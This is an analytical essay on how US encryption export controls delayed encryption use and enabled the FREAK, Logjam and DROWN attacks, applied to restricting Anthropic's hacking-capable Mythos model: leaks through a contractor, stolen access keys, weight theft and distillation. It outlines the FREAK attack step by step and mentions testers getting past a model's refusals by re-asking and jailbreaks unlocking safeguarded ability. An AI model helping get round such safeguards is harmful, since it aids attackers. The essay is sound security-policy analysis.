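Few of the foreign products were built into software that people already used. The council cited a study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The study found no general-purpose software with encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so when they shipped weak encryption or none, most of the world's users got the same.

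The controls affected Americans too, although strong encryption was legal for them. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau, both then at the computer company Sun Microsystems, explained why in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. It could make a stronger edition for Americans, but two editions cost more to build and usually had to work with each other. Foreign customers would also know that they were getting the weaker edition. Too few Americans demanded better security for companies to accept these drawbacks.

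The National Research Council found this in particular products. Americans could buy a boxed copy of Netscape's browser with 128-bit encryption or download an edition limited to 40 bits. Because the download was more convenient, far more Americans used the weaker edition. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the council expected many would not bother. Another company thought export permission would be too hard to get, so it removed all the encryption from a product, including functions for checking users' identities that the rules allowed it to export. The FBI also told the council that the controls had quite possibly held back sales of encryption to Americans.

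Slowing the ordinary use of encryption helped the intelligence agencies even though some of their targets already had practically unbreakable encryption. Diffie and Landau explained that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. An encrypted message stands out and is worth recording when few people use encryption, but when many do, even with 40-bit keys, there are too many to store and the equipment can't easily pick out the interesting ones. A foreign dissident or spy could download PGP without causing this problem, but a popular American program that encrypted everyone's messages by default would have caused it.

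The US government also thought its controls worked. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) described them as potentially "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The law required the government to assess its own controls, and the bureau gave no figures for how many people abroad used encryption. The rules were also much looser by then. In the 2000 fiscal year, the government denied only 9 of the 1,094 licence applications it processed. But Diffie and Landau, who thought the new rules were still too strict, made the same argument about a few dominant suppliers. They concluded that the policy of preventing the widespread use of encryption had succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

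Schneier recalled officials arguing that there were no foreign encryption products and then, when surveys found hundreds, that those products were no good. He replied that most cryptography researchers worked at universities outside the United States. When the US government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, ten of the fifteen submissions came from abroad. He was right that the controls could not keep expertise inside the country, but the skill of Belgian cryptographers did not change which software came installed on office computers in Brussels.

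Schneier and his co-authors came close to this distinction in their 2016 survey, where they argued against laws that would make companies give the police access to encrypted products. They wrote that criminals could easily switch to foreign alternatives, so such a law would mostly affect people who did not care enough about surveillance to switch. Export-grade browsers had the same effect, since only people who cared enough installed Fortify.

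It is harder to say how long the controls delayed the use of encryption. Banisar, a critic of the controls, conceded in *Stopping Science* (1999) that the government had held back widespread adoption for more than twenty years. He did not attribute all of the delay to export rules. The NSA had also tried to control research funding, and in 1978 it used a secrecy law to order inventors not to discuss their encryption devices. One had designed a voice scrambler that he planned to sell for $100. The agency withdrew the orders after they became public.

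Lack of interest probably contributed to the delay too. The National Research Council noted that few Americans used encryption either, and attributed this to both the controls and a general lack of concern about security. Comparing the United States with other countries does not separate these causes, because the controls had weakened American products as well. Diffie and Landau wrote that encryption was also difficult to build into communication systems and of little use until nearly everyone had it, which discouraged investment. There is good evidence that the controls caused some of the delay, since people on both sides accepted that they did and the council traced the delay to specific products. But nobody has worked out how much of Banisar's twenty-year delay would have happened without the controls.

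### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

The weak encryption that companies built for export lasted much longer than the rules that required it. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two sides agree on which encryption to use, then exchange a secret from which they make their keys. The export rules limited the key that scrambled the data to 40 bits and the public keys used to exchange the secret to 512 bits. Public keys need to be much longer than ordinary keys because an attacker can break them by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every possible key.

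Engineers therefore built export-grade modes into SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that secure web connections. After January 2000 hardly anyone needed those modes, but many websites kept accepting them so that very old browsers could still connect. Modern browsers did not request them, but in 2015 and 2016 researchers found three ways to use them against people with those browsers.

They announced the first, called FREAK, on 3 March 2015. It worked against websites that still supported export-grade RSA, a public-key method, and browsers with a particular bug. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described it in *Attack of the week* (2015). An attacker had to control part of the network between the browser and the website, such as a Wi-Fi router. The attack then went as follows:

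1. The browser asks for a normal RSA connection, and the attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit public key.
3. The browser should reject this key because it never asked for a weak one, but the bug makes it accept. It uses the key to encrypt the secret and sends it back.
4. The attacker, who has already broken the 512-bit key, decrypts the secret and can then read or change anything on the connection.

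Many websites used the same weak key until their server restarted, so an attacker had time to break it in advance. Researchers broke a key on the NSA's website this way for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). They could then insert content into the pages a visitor saw, but they had no access to the agency's internal network.

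Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that accepted the weak keys. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted them, as did 9.6% of secure servers at the million most popular web addresses. A visitor was at risk only if the browser also had the bug, as Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome did. A week later, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted export-grade keys.

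Logjam, which followed in May 2015, used a different method of exchanging secrets, called Diffie-Hellman. The two sides agree on a prime number $p$ and another number $g$. The browser picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by $p$. The website picks its own secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each side can then calculate the same shared secret,

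$$g^{ab} \bmod p.$$

An eavesdropper sees $p$, $g$ and the two results but needs $a$ or $b$ to get the secret. Finding either is extremely hard when $p$ is large enough but practical when $p$ has only 512 bits.

Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself, so it did not need a bug in the browser. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explained in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that a website signs the numbers it sends but not the mode it is using. An attacker could ask the website for export-grade Diffie-Hellman and tell the browser that the website had chosen the normal kind. The browser then accepted the 512-bit prime because its signature was valid.

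Most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime, and many websites used the same one. Some versions of Apache, a popular web server program, came with a 512-bit prime built in. Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were open to the attack, and that 92% of those used one of two primes. After a week of preparation for each prime, they could break a single connection in about 70 seconds.

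DROWN, an attack announced in March 2016, exploited SSLv2, a 1995 protocol that a newer version had replaced within a year. The attacker did not need to interfere with the visitor's connection. A browser using the latest version of TLS could still be at risk if the website's server also accepted SSLv2. A separate mail server that accepted SSLv2 and used the same RSA key could also expose the website.

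The attacker recorded about 1,000 ordinary connections and then sent altered copies of their encrypted secrets to the server over SSLv2. The server's replies used 40-bit export-grade encryption, which the attacker broke to learn whether each altered secret had the right format. After enough replies, the attacker could work out the original secret for one of the recorded connections.

This took about $2^{50}$ computing steps, roughly a thousand times the number of possible 40-bit keys. The student who found a single 40-bit key in 1996 had needed eight days. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) reports completing the whole attack in under eight hours on rented computers for $440. It found that 33% of all secure web servers were vulnerable, and 22% of those with certificates that browsers trusted. According to the attack's website, users could not protect themselves by updating their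 browsers, because only the people running the servers could fix the problem.

In her slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer who worked on the Logjam and DROWN attacks, puts the share of popular sites at risk at 10% for FREAK, 8% for Logjam and 25% for DROWN. Many sites may have been vulnerable to more than one attack, so the figures can't be added. They also measure only how many sites were vulnerable, and nobody knows how many connections criminals or governments actually broke.

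All three attacks relied on weak modes that engineers had added because of the export rules, though programmers' mistakes and old settings that website owners had left on for years also contributed. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian blamed export regulations for weakening the design of the protocols so badly that it harmed people using modern encryption. Many of those people were Americans, whom the rules were never meant to restrict.

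### How far the comparison with AI goes

The encryption controls slowed ordinary use for years, but determined users got around them. That suited agencies trying to read large amounts of foreign communication. A similar result would be much less useful for an AI model that is good at hacking, because a few determined attackers can do great damage. Ordinary programmers would be the most likely to go without the model, which they could have used to find and fix flaws in their own software.

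The encryption controls are a poor guide to how long developers can keep a model from determined attackers. A handful of programmers could write good encryption software from published mathematics, and anyone with a copy could pass it on. Training a frontier model takes far more money and computing power, and approved partners never receive the weights of Mythos. A developer may therefore be able to keep a model from determined attackers for longer than the US government could keep encryption software such as PGP from them.

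Export-grade encryption also did lasting damage because it remained on thousands of computers whose owners had forgotten about it. An outdated filter on Fable is unlikely to last fifteen years, because Anthropic runs the model. But if a filter blocks a question that would have led a programmer to a flaw, that flaw could stay in the software long after Anthropic has removed the filter.

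## How access and capability leak from approved users

An approved partner using Mythos has only an account, not a copy of the model. If someone steals the partner's login, Anthropic can close the account, and the thief keeps only the answers already received, including any working attacks. If someone steals the weights, however, the developer can't get them back or switch them off. The same was true of the encryption program PGP, because users had their own copies.

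A capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This doesn't require stealing an account or a file. The stronger model's developer can cut off access to that model, but it can't remove what the other model has already learned.

### The Discord group that used Mythos Preview

A few people without Anthropic's approval were using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced it. They belonged to a private Discord channel where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez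 (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that this helped the group get in.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning an outside supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's core systems. According to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), three people were involved, and Anthropic had cut off their access by 28 April. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published, so the leak lasted at least two weeks and at most about three.

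It is less clear what the group did with the model. Its members described themselves as curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. It is also unclear when Anthropic found out, but its statement referred to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests that it may have learned about the group from journalists. If so, its own monitoring had missed the group for two weeks. A developer can easily cut off hosted access, but only after noticing the misuse.

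David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. He also said that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence that China had access, but the lack of public reports isn't very reassuring, because a foreign intelligence agency would have more skill than the Discord group and no reason to show Bloomberg that it had access.

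Criminals have already used stolen access to other Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole a company's access keys, the codes that let its programs use an AI model, from its software suppliers. The hackers used Claude through one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic suspects they were working with ShinyHunters, an extortion group. It found no hacking with Fable or Mythos in the period it reviewed, which ended in August.

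Members of Anthropic's verification program must now replace their keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the key in the ShinyHunters case would have stopped working within a week unless the hackers had also stolen its replacement. The rule would have done less to stop the Discord group, which had help from someone with a legitimate connection to Anthropic.

### How the risk grows with the number of partners

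Lindner's point about adding partners can be put into numbers. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and had about 200 after the June expansion. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year. That 1% is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measured rate. If a leak at one partner has no bearing on leaks at the others, then the chance of at least one leak in a year among $n$ partners, each with chance $p$, is

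$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each approved partner independently has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. These totals depend heavily on the assumed 1%. If better security cut each partner's chance to 0.1%, they would fall to about 5% and 18%, so 200 partners with better security could be safer than 50 without it.

Many partners use the same cloud companies, contractors and security software, so one break-in could expose several at once. If each partner's own chance of a leak stays at 1% a year, these connections make a year with any leak less likely than if partners were independent, but they make it more likely that many partners leak together. In the extreme case, all 200 depend on a single supplier and leak only when it does. The chance of a leak in a given year is then 1%, but any leak would affect all 200.

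The formula also treats all partners as equally likely to leak, although an attacker would look for the weakest. It leaves out Anthropic's own contractors, even though the April leak came through one of them. It also doesn't distinguish between access by three curious people on Discord and access by an intelligence agency.

### Stolen weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers, whose applications it reviewed case by case. About a week later, someone posted a public download link for the weights on the forum 4chan. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove the ones on people's own machines. The leak did little obvious harm, because LLaMA was far less capable at hacking than Mythos. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next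 version.

Partners in today's programs could not repeat the LLaMA leak, because they never receive the weights. A thief would have to steal the weights from the developer or from a cloud company that runs the model. This could do much more damage than stealing an account. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor.

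There is little public evidence about how well developers protect their weights in 2026, and most of it comes from the developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Fortune broke the news of Mythos's existence after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database.

A lapse of that kind is weak evidence about the security of the weights, because a company can protect them with separate defences. Anthropic announced one such defence in May 2025, a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so the limit makes copying them slower and gives staff a better chance of noticing.

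### How distillation works

A developer can distill a stronger model even if its weights are secret, because distillation only requires the model's answers. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the good ones word by word. The most useful answers include the reasoning steps as well as the result.

The term "distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces it to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which a smaller model learned to match the probabilities that a larger one assigned to different outputs. Customers of a hosted model usually see only its text output, so developers who distil a rival's model train on that text.

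Developers can get a lot of use from a small number of another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

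The copy is usually weaker than the original, especially when it is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with versions of Qwen trained on R1's answers. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. About 4 billion tokens of text are enough for this kind of training, and Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, might have collected 100 billion from Claude.

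### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic first accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had generated more than 16 million exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven laboratories. It attributed the largest, of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba, which it said had used the answers to train three versions of Qwen.

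On 8 September the US government made the same accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, not a supplement to it.

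The advisory details which models each company used, but some of those details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they listed include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may still have distilled other American models, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models were distilled to train which others.

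China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to similar accusations in July, calling them baseless and saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry described distillation as "a common practice" and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. A longer ministry statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), also objected to restricted access itself, describing the broad geographic limits in some American companies' user agreements as unfair terms and an abuse of their market position.

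The ministry was right that distillation is common and often legitimate. It is not illegal in itself, and developers regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, and using fake accounts is a form of fraud whatever the customer does with the answers. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials, in talks in Chengdu in July, said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

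### How much distillation explains

The same US official said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters (via AsiaOne) that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and supports a tough line on China, has also called it only "part of the reason", according to Just Security.

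The large totals that Anthropic and the US agencies published show how hard Chinese companies tried to collect answers, but not how much worse their models would have been without them. Epoch AI tried to estimate the benefit, though it described the evidence as patchy. It thought distillation could let a developer reach similar results with several times less computing. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, so savings of that size would narrow the gap without closing it. The copied models may also be better at benchmarks than at other work, and a developer usually still has to train its model by trial and error to get strong reasoning.

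*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress would not slow much if American companies cut off access to their models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reaches a similar conclusion, based on visits to the laboratories. China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and other professionals to produce training data, so independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot get it by distilling American models. Laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business, so they need distillation less. Losing access to American models would therefore set some laboratories back only until Chinese suppliers filled the gap.

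That argument rested partly on Anthropic not having publicly accused any large Chinese technology company, but Anthropic has since attributed the biggest campaign it has measured to Alibaba. Alibaba may have needed the answers less than Moonshot did, but it evidently still wanted them.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has argued that models built through distillation may lose their abilities as American companies get better at blocking it. A model already trained on Claude's answers will keep the abilities it gained, so this argument can only apply to later models. Those would fall behind if their developers could not get new answers and had not found a way to train models without them.

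Distillation is probably a valuable shortcut, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. Developers can also reach the same capabilities through their own research, so even if American companies could block distillation perfectly, the benefit would be limited.

### What a public version gives away

Restricting Mythos Preview closed off distillation for a time. Between 7 April and the release of Fable 5 in June, the public had no version of the model to query. Anthropic has not observed any attempt to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. With a few hundred approved customers, Anthropic would also have a good chance of noticing one that suddenly sent millions of queries a day. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Epoch AI wrote that keeping the most powerful models for select customers would make it hard for rivals to keep up by distilling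 them.

Once Fable 5 was public, anyone with an account could question a filtered version of the restricted model. The NSA, CISA and FBI said that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, about five weeks after Fable 5, and Fable was unavailable for part of that time. Five weeks is very little time to train a large model from scratch, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot probably used Fable's answers to improve a model it had already mostly trained. In July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce also cited the timing, accusing Washington of ignoring how quickly Chinese models followed American ones.

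Fable's filters limit what a distiller can collect. A distiller who asks it to write an attack gets only a weaker model's answer. But Fable still answers most questions about programming and reasoning at full strength, and a distiller can train a model on those answers. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the training examples contain little about either. The distilled model also does not inherit the original's safeguards.

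Anthropic benefits commercially if governments treat distillation as a danger, so its finding deserves some caution. But the finding is consistent with how Mythos Preview became good at hacking, which was through better reasoning about code. If hacking skill can emerge that way in the original model, some of it could plausibly emerge in a distilled copy.

The filters are therefore better at stopping a customer from using Fable for an attack than at stopping a rival from building a model that could carry one out. Anthropic could prevent the latter more reliably by withholding Fable too, but then ordinary programmers would lose access. As a less drastic response, the US agencies suggested that developers subtly make their answers to suspected distillers less useful for training. But a developer could suspect the wrong customer, who may not realise that the answers have become worse.

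### Checking who the customer is

To block distillation or give looser filters only to approved people, a developer has to know who is using an account. Anthropic checks the identity of anyone who applies for its Defense tier, but ordinary accounts are much easier to get. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

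Even a real customer may be relaying someone else's questions. Anthropic investigated one account because of a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A passport check would have identified only the reseller, at best. Anthropic now argues that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users, with checks on their institutions and records of what they ask.

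Companies are also hard to identify because a parent company can buy through a subsidiary in a different country. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had obtained AI services from OpenAI and Google through subsidiaries in Singapore. The Pentagon lists all three parents as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because US export controls on AI did not cover the subsidiaries of restricted companies.

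Developers set different rules on who can use their models. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its rules, and has suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. A company that one developer turns away may therefore be able to buy from another.

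The Atlantic Council compares these subsidiaries with those of spyware companies, which sell software for secretly monitoring phones and computers. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which sets common export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. A survey of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 found that sellers repeatedly set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used one to reach European customers after Israel's export controls limited its sales.

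The comparison is a little loose, because the spyware companies moved so that they could keep selling, while the Chinese companies use subsidiaries to buy. A spyware company can take its product to a new country, but a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore still depends on an American company to answer its queries, and that company can close the account once it learns who the owner is. Still, both cases show that a rule achieves little when it relies on a company's name and address.

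The Atlantic Council recommends requiring resellers and business customers to disclose who ultimately owns them, and tracking the executives and owners of restricted companies when they reappear at new ones. It also recommends that American allies adopt similar rules, so that a company can't avoid them by moving its purchases to another country. Ownership checks could have identified the subsidiaries in Singapore, but they would not have stopped the contractor who helped the Discord group, since Anthropic's supplier already knew who that person was.

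## How long a head start lasts and what defenders do with it

Anthropic described Project Glasswing as a way of giving defenders "a head start". That helps only if they repair their software before attackers catch up. After a flaw is found, someone has to check that it is real, report it to the program's maintainers, and write and publish a fix. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the fix.

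Attackers need only one way to get a comparable model, so the date $t_o$ that ends the head start is the earliest of these:

$$t_o = \min(t_{\text{rival}},\ t_{\text{open}},\ t_{\text{stolen}},\ t_{\text{jailbreak}}).$$

By this definition Mythos Preview had no head start, because the Discord group was using it on the first day. But three curious people did little harm, so it is more useful to say a head start ends when would-be attackers get the capability.

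Let $R$ be the time between partners getting the model and most users installing the fix for a particular flaw. If the head start $H$ is shorter than $R$, attackers with a comparable model can use the flaw for the remaining time,

$$E = \max(0,\ R - H).$$

For example, a partner might find a flaw in a widely used program one month after getting the restricted model and send the maintainers a checked report in month 2. If the maintainers publish a fix in month 5 and most users have installed it by month 8, $R$ is eight months.

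| How outsiders first get a comparable model | Head start | State of the flaw at that point | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival already sells one to the public | None | Nobody has found it | 8 months |
| A rival releases one in month 3 | 3 months | Maintainers are writing a fix | 5 months |
| An open-weight model comes out in month 7 | 7 months | The fix is out, but many users haven't installed it | 1 month |
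| An open-weight model comes out in month 12 | 12 months | Most users have installed the fix | None |

If a rival already sells a comparable model, the restriction adds nothing, because users would be exposed for eight months with or without it. Even a long head start can be too short if users install the fix slowly. If installation took 20 months, a 12-month head start would still leave users exposed for eight. That is better than 20, but the difference may not matter to an attacker who needs only one successful break-in.

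The example assumes that defenders work equally fast with or without the restriction. But the restriction also keeps the model from many defenders, which may slow the repairs.

### Anthropic's forecast after six months

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so in early December it was too soon to call the forecast wrong.

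OpenAI had a model close behind Mythos Preview from the start. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was two or three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal. Epoch AI explained that testers had sometimes used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference.

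By August OpenAI was delaying Astra because of its critical hacking abilities, so a second company very probably had a Mythos-class model about four months after Anthropic did.

The public evidence doesn't yet support the word "many". In CyScenarioBench, a benchmark made by the security company Irregular, a model has to carry out a simulated attack from beginning to end. In June, Epoch AI listed scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 0% for both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Google has since released stronger models, but Anthropic's November comparison has no CyScenarioBench score for Gemini 4 Carbon. A company may also have a capable model that it hasn't released or let outsiders test.

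CyScenarioBench is no longer very useful for comparing developers' models. Irregular told Epoch AI in June that scores were comparable across developers, but Anthropic stated in a footnote added in November that each developer's scores come from different tasks. The scores of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 therefore don't establish which model is better at hacking.

Comparisons among Anthropic's own models are more informative. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, while the earlier Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations could use, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 also did better on CVE Rediscovery, with 81.3% against 78.3%. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the public with safeguards on, so on these tests a public product had more underlying hacking ability than a restricted one. Only the safeguards kept ordinary customers from using that ability, and a good enough jailbreak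 could have given them access to it without any rival catching up.

### How far open-weight models lag

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, its arrival ends the head start more completely than a rival's hosted product would.

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

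AISI described this lag as the time defenders have to prepare. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. In its full assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

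In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by 6 to 7 months on Epoch's own hacking index. AISI's earlier tests used a different measure, so the gap had not necessarily grown since then. The choice of tests can matter a lot. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 general benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is.

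No open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in these studies, and AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict when one would. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026, so on the old trend the best closed models would have reached its level in about November 2026. Open-weight models following 6 to 7 months behind would reach it in May or June 2027, around the end of Anthropic's forecast window. However, Epoch AI gave a range of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, so the date could fall anywhere from January to December 2027.

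The estimate also assumes that progress continues at the old rate, which may be too slow. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking ability from eight months to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate. If open-weight developers can make the same jump, they will catch up sooner.

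Approved partners' models also improve in the meantime. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the corporate network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower. Partners may therefore keep a lead over outsiders after the April capability has become common. That lead helps them find new flaws, but it does not protect a program whose users haven't fixed the old ones.

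### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

Some security researchers think part of the capability was never scarce. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes an experiment at AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, isolated the relevant code and gave it to cheaper models, most of them open-weight.

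In one test, all eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that would let an outsider take complete control of a machine. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder to detect. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified the full problem, but Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

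AISLE had done part of the work by choosing the code for the models to examine. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objected that the models had also received detailed context and hints about what to look for. A model searching on its own has to find the dangerous function among perhaps hundreds of thousands of files.

A reader then tried one of the small models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated this test three times with each of six models. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time about both the flawed and the repaired code. Three of the others reported a flaw in the repaired code on every run.

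Mistakes like these would make a model almost useless for searching a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten but wrongly flags half of the others will produce 5,005 reports, of which about one in 500 is real. Fort agreed that false alarms were a problem, but argued that a well-designed system around the model could filter them out.

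AISLE's record with real software is better evidence for this view than its experiment. Its system had found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort complained that critics were confusing small experiments with this work. In a follow-up post, AISLE argued that the defensive capability "was, fortunately, never locked inside Mythos in the first place". The company has a commercial reason to say so, but other people confirmed the flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, also noted that AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

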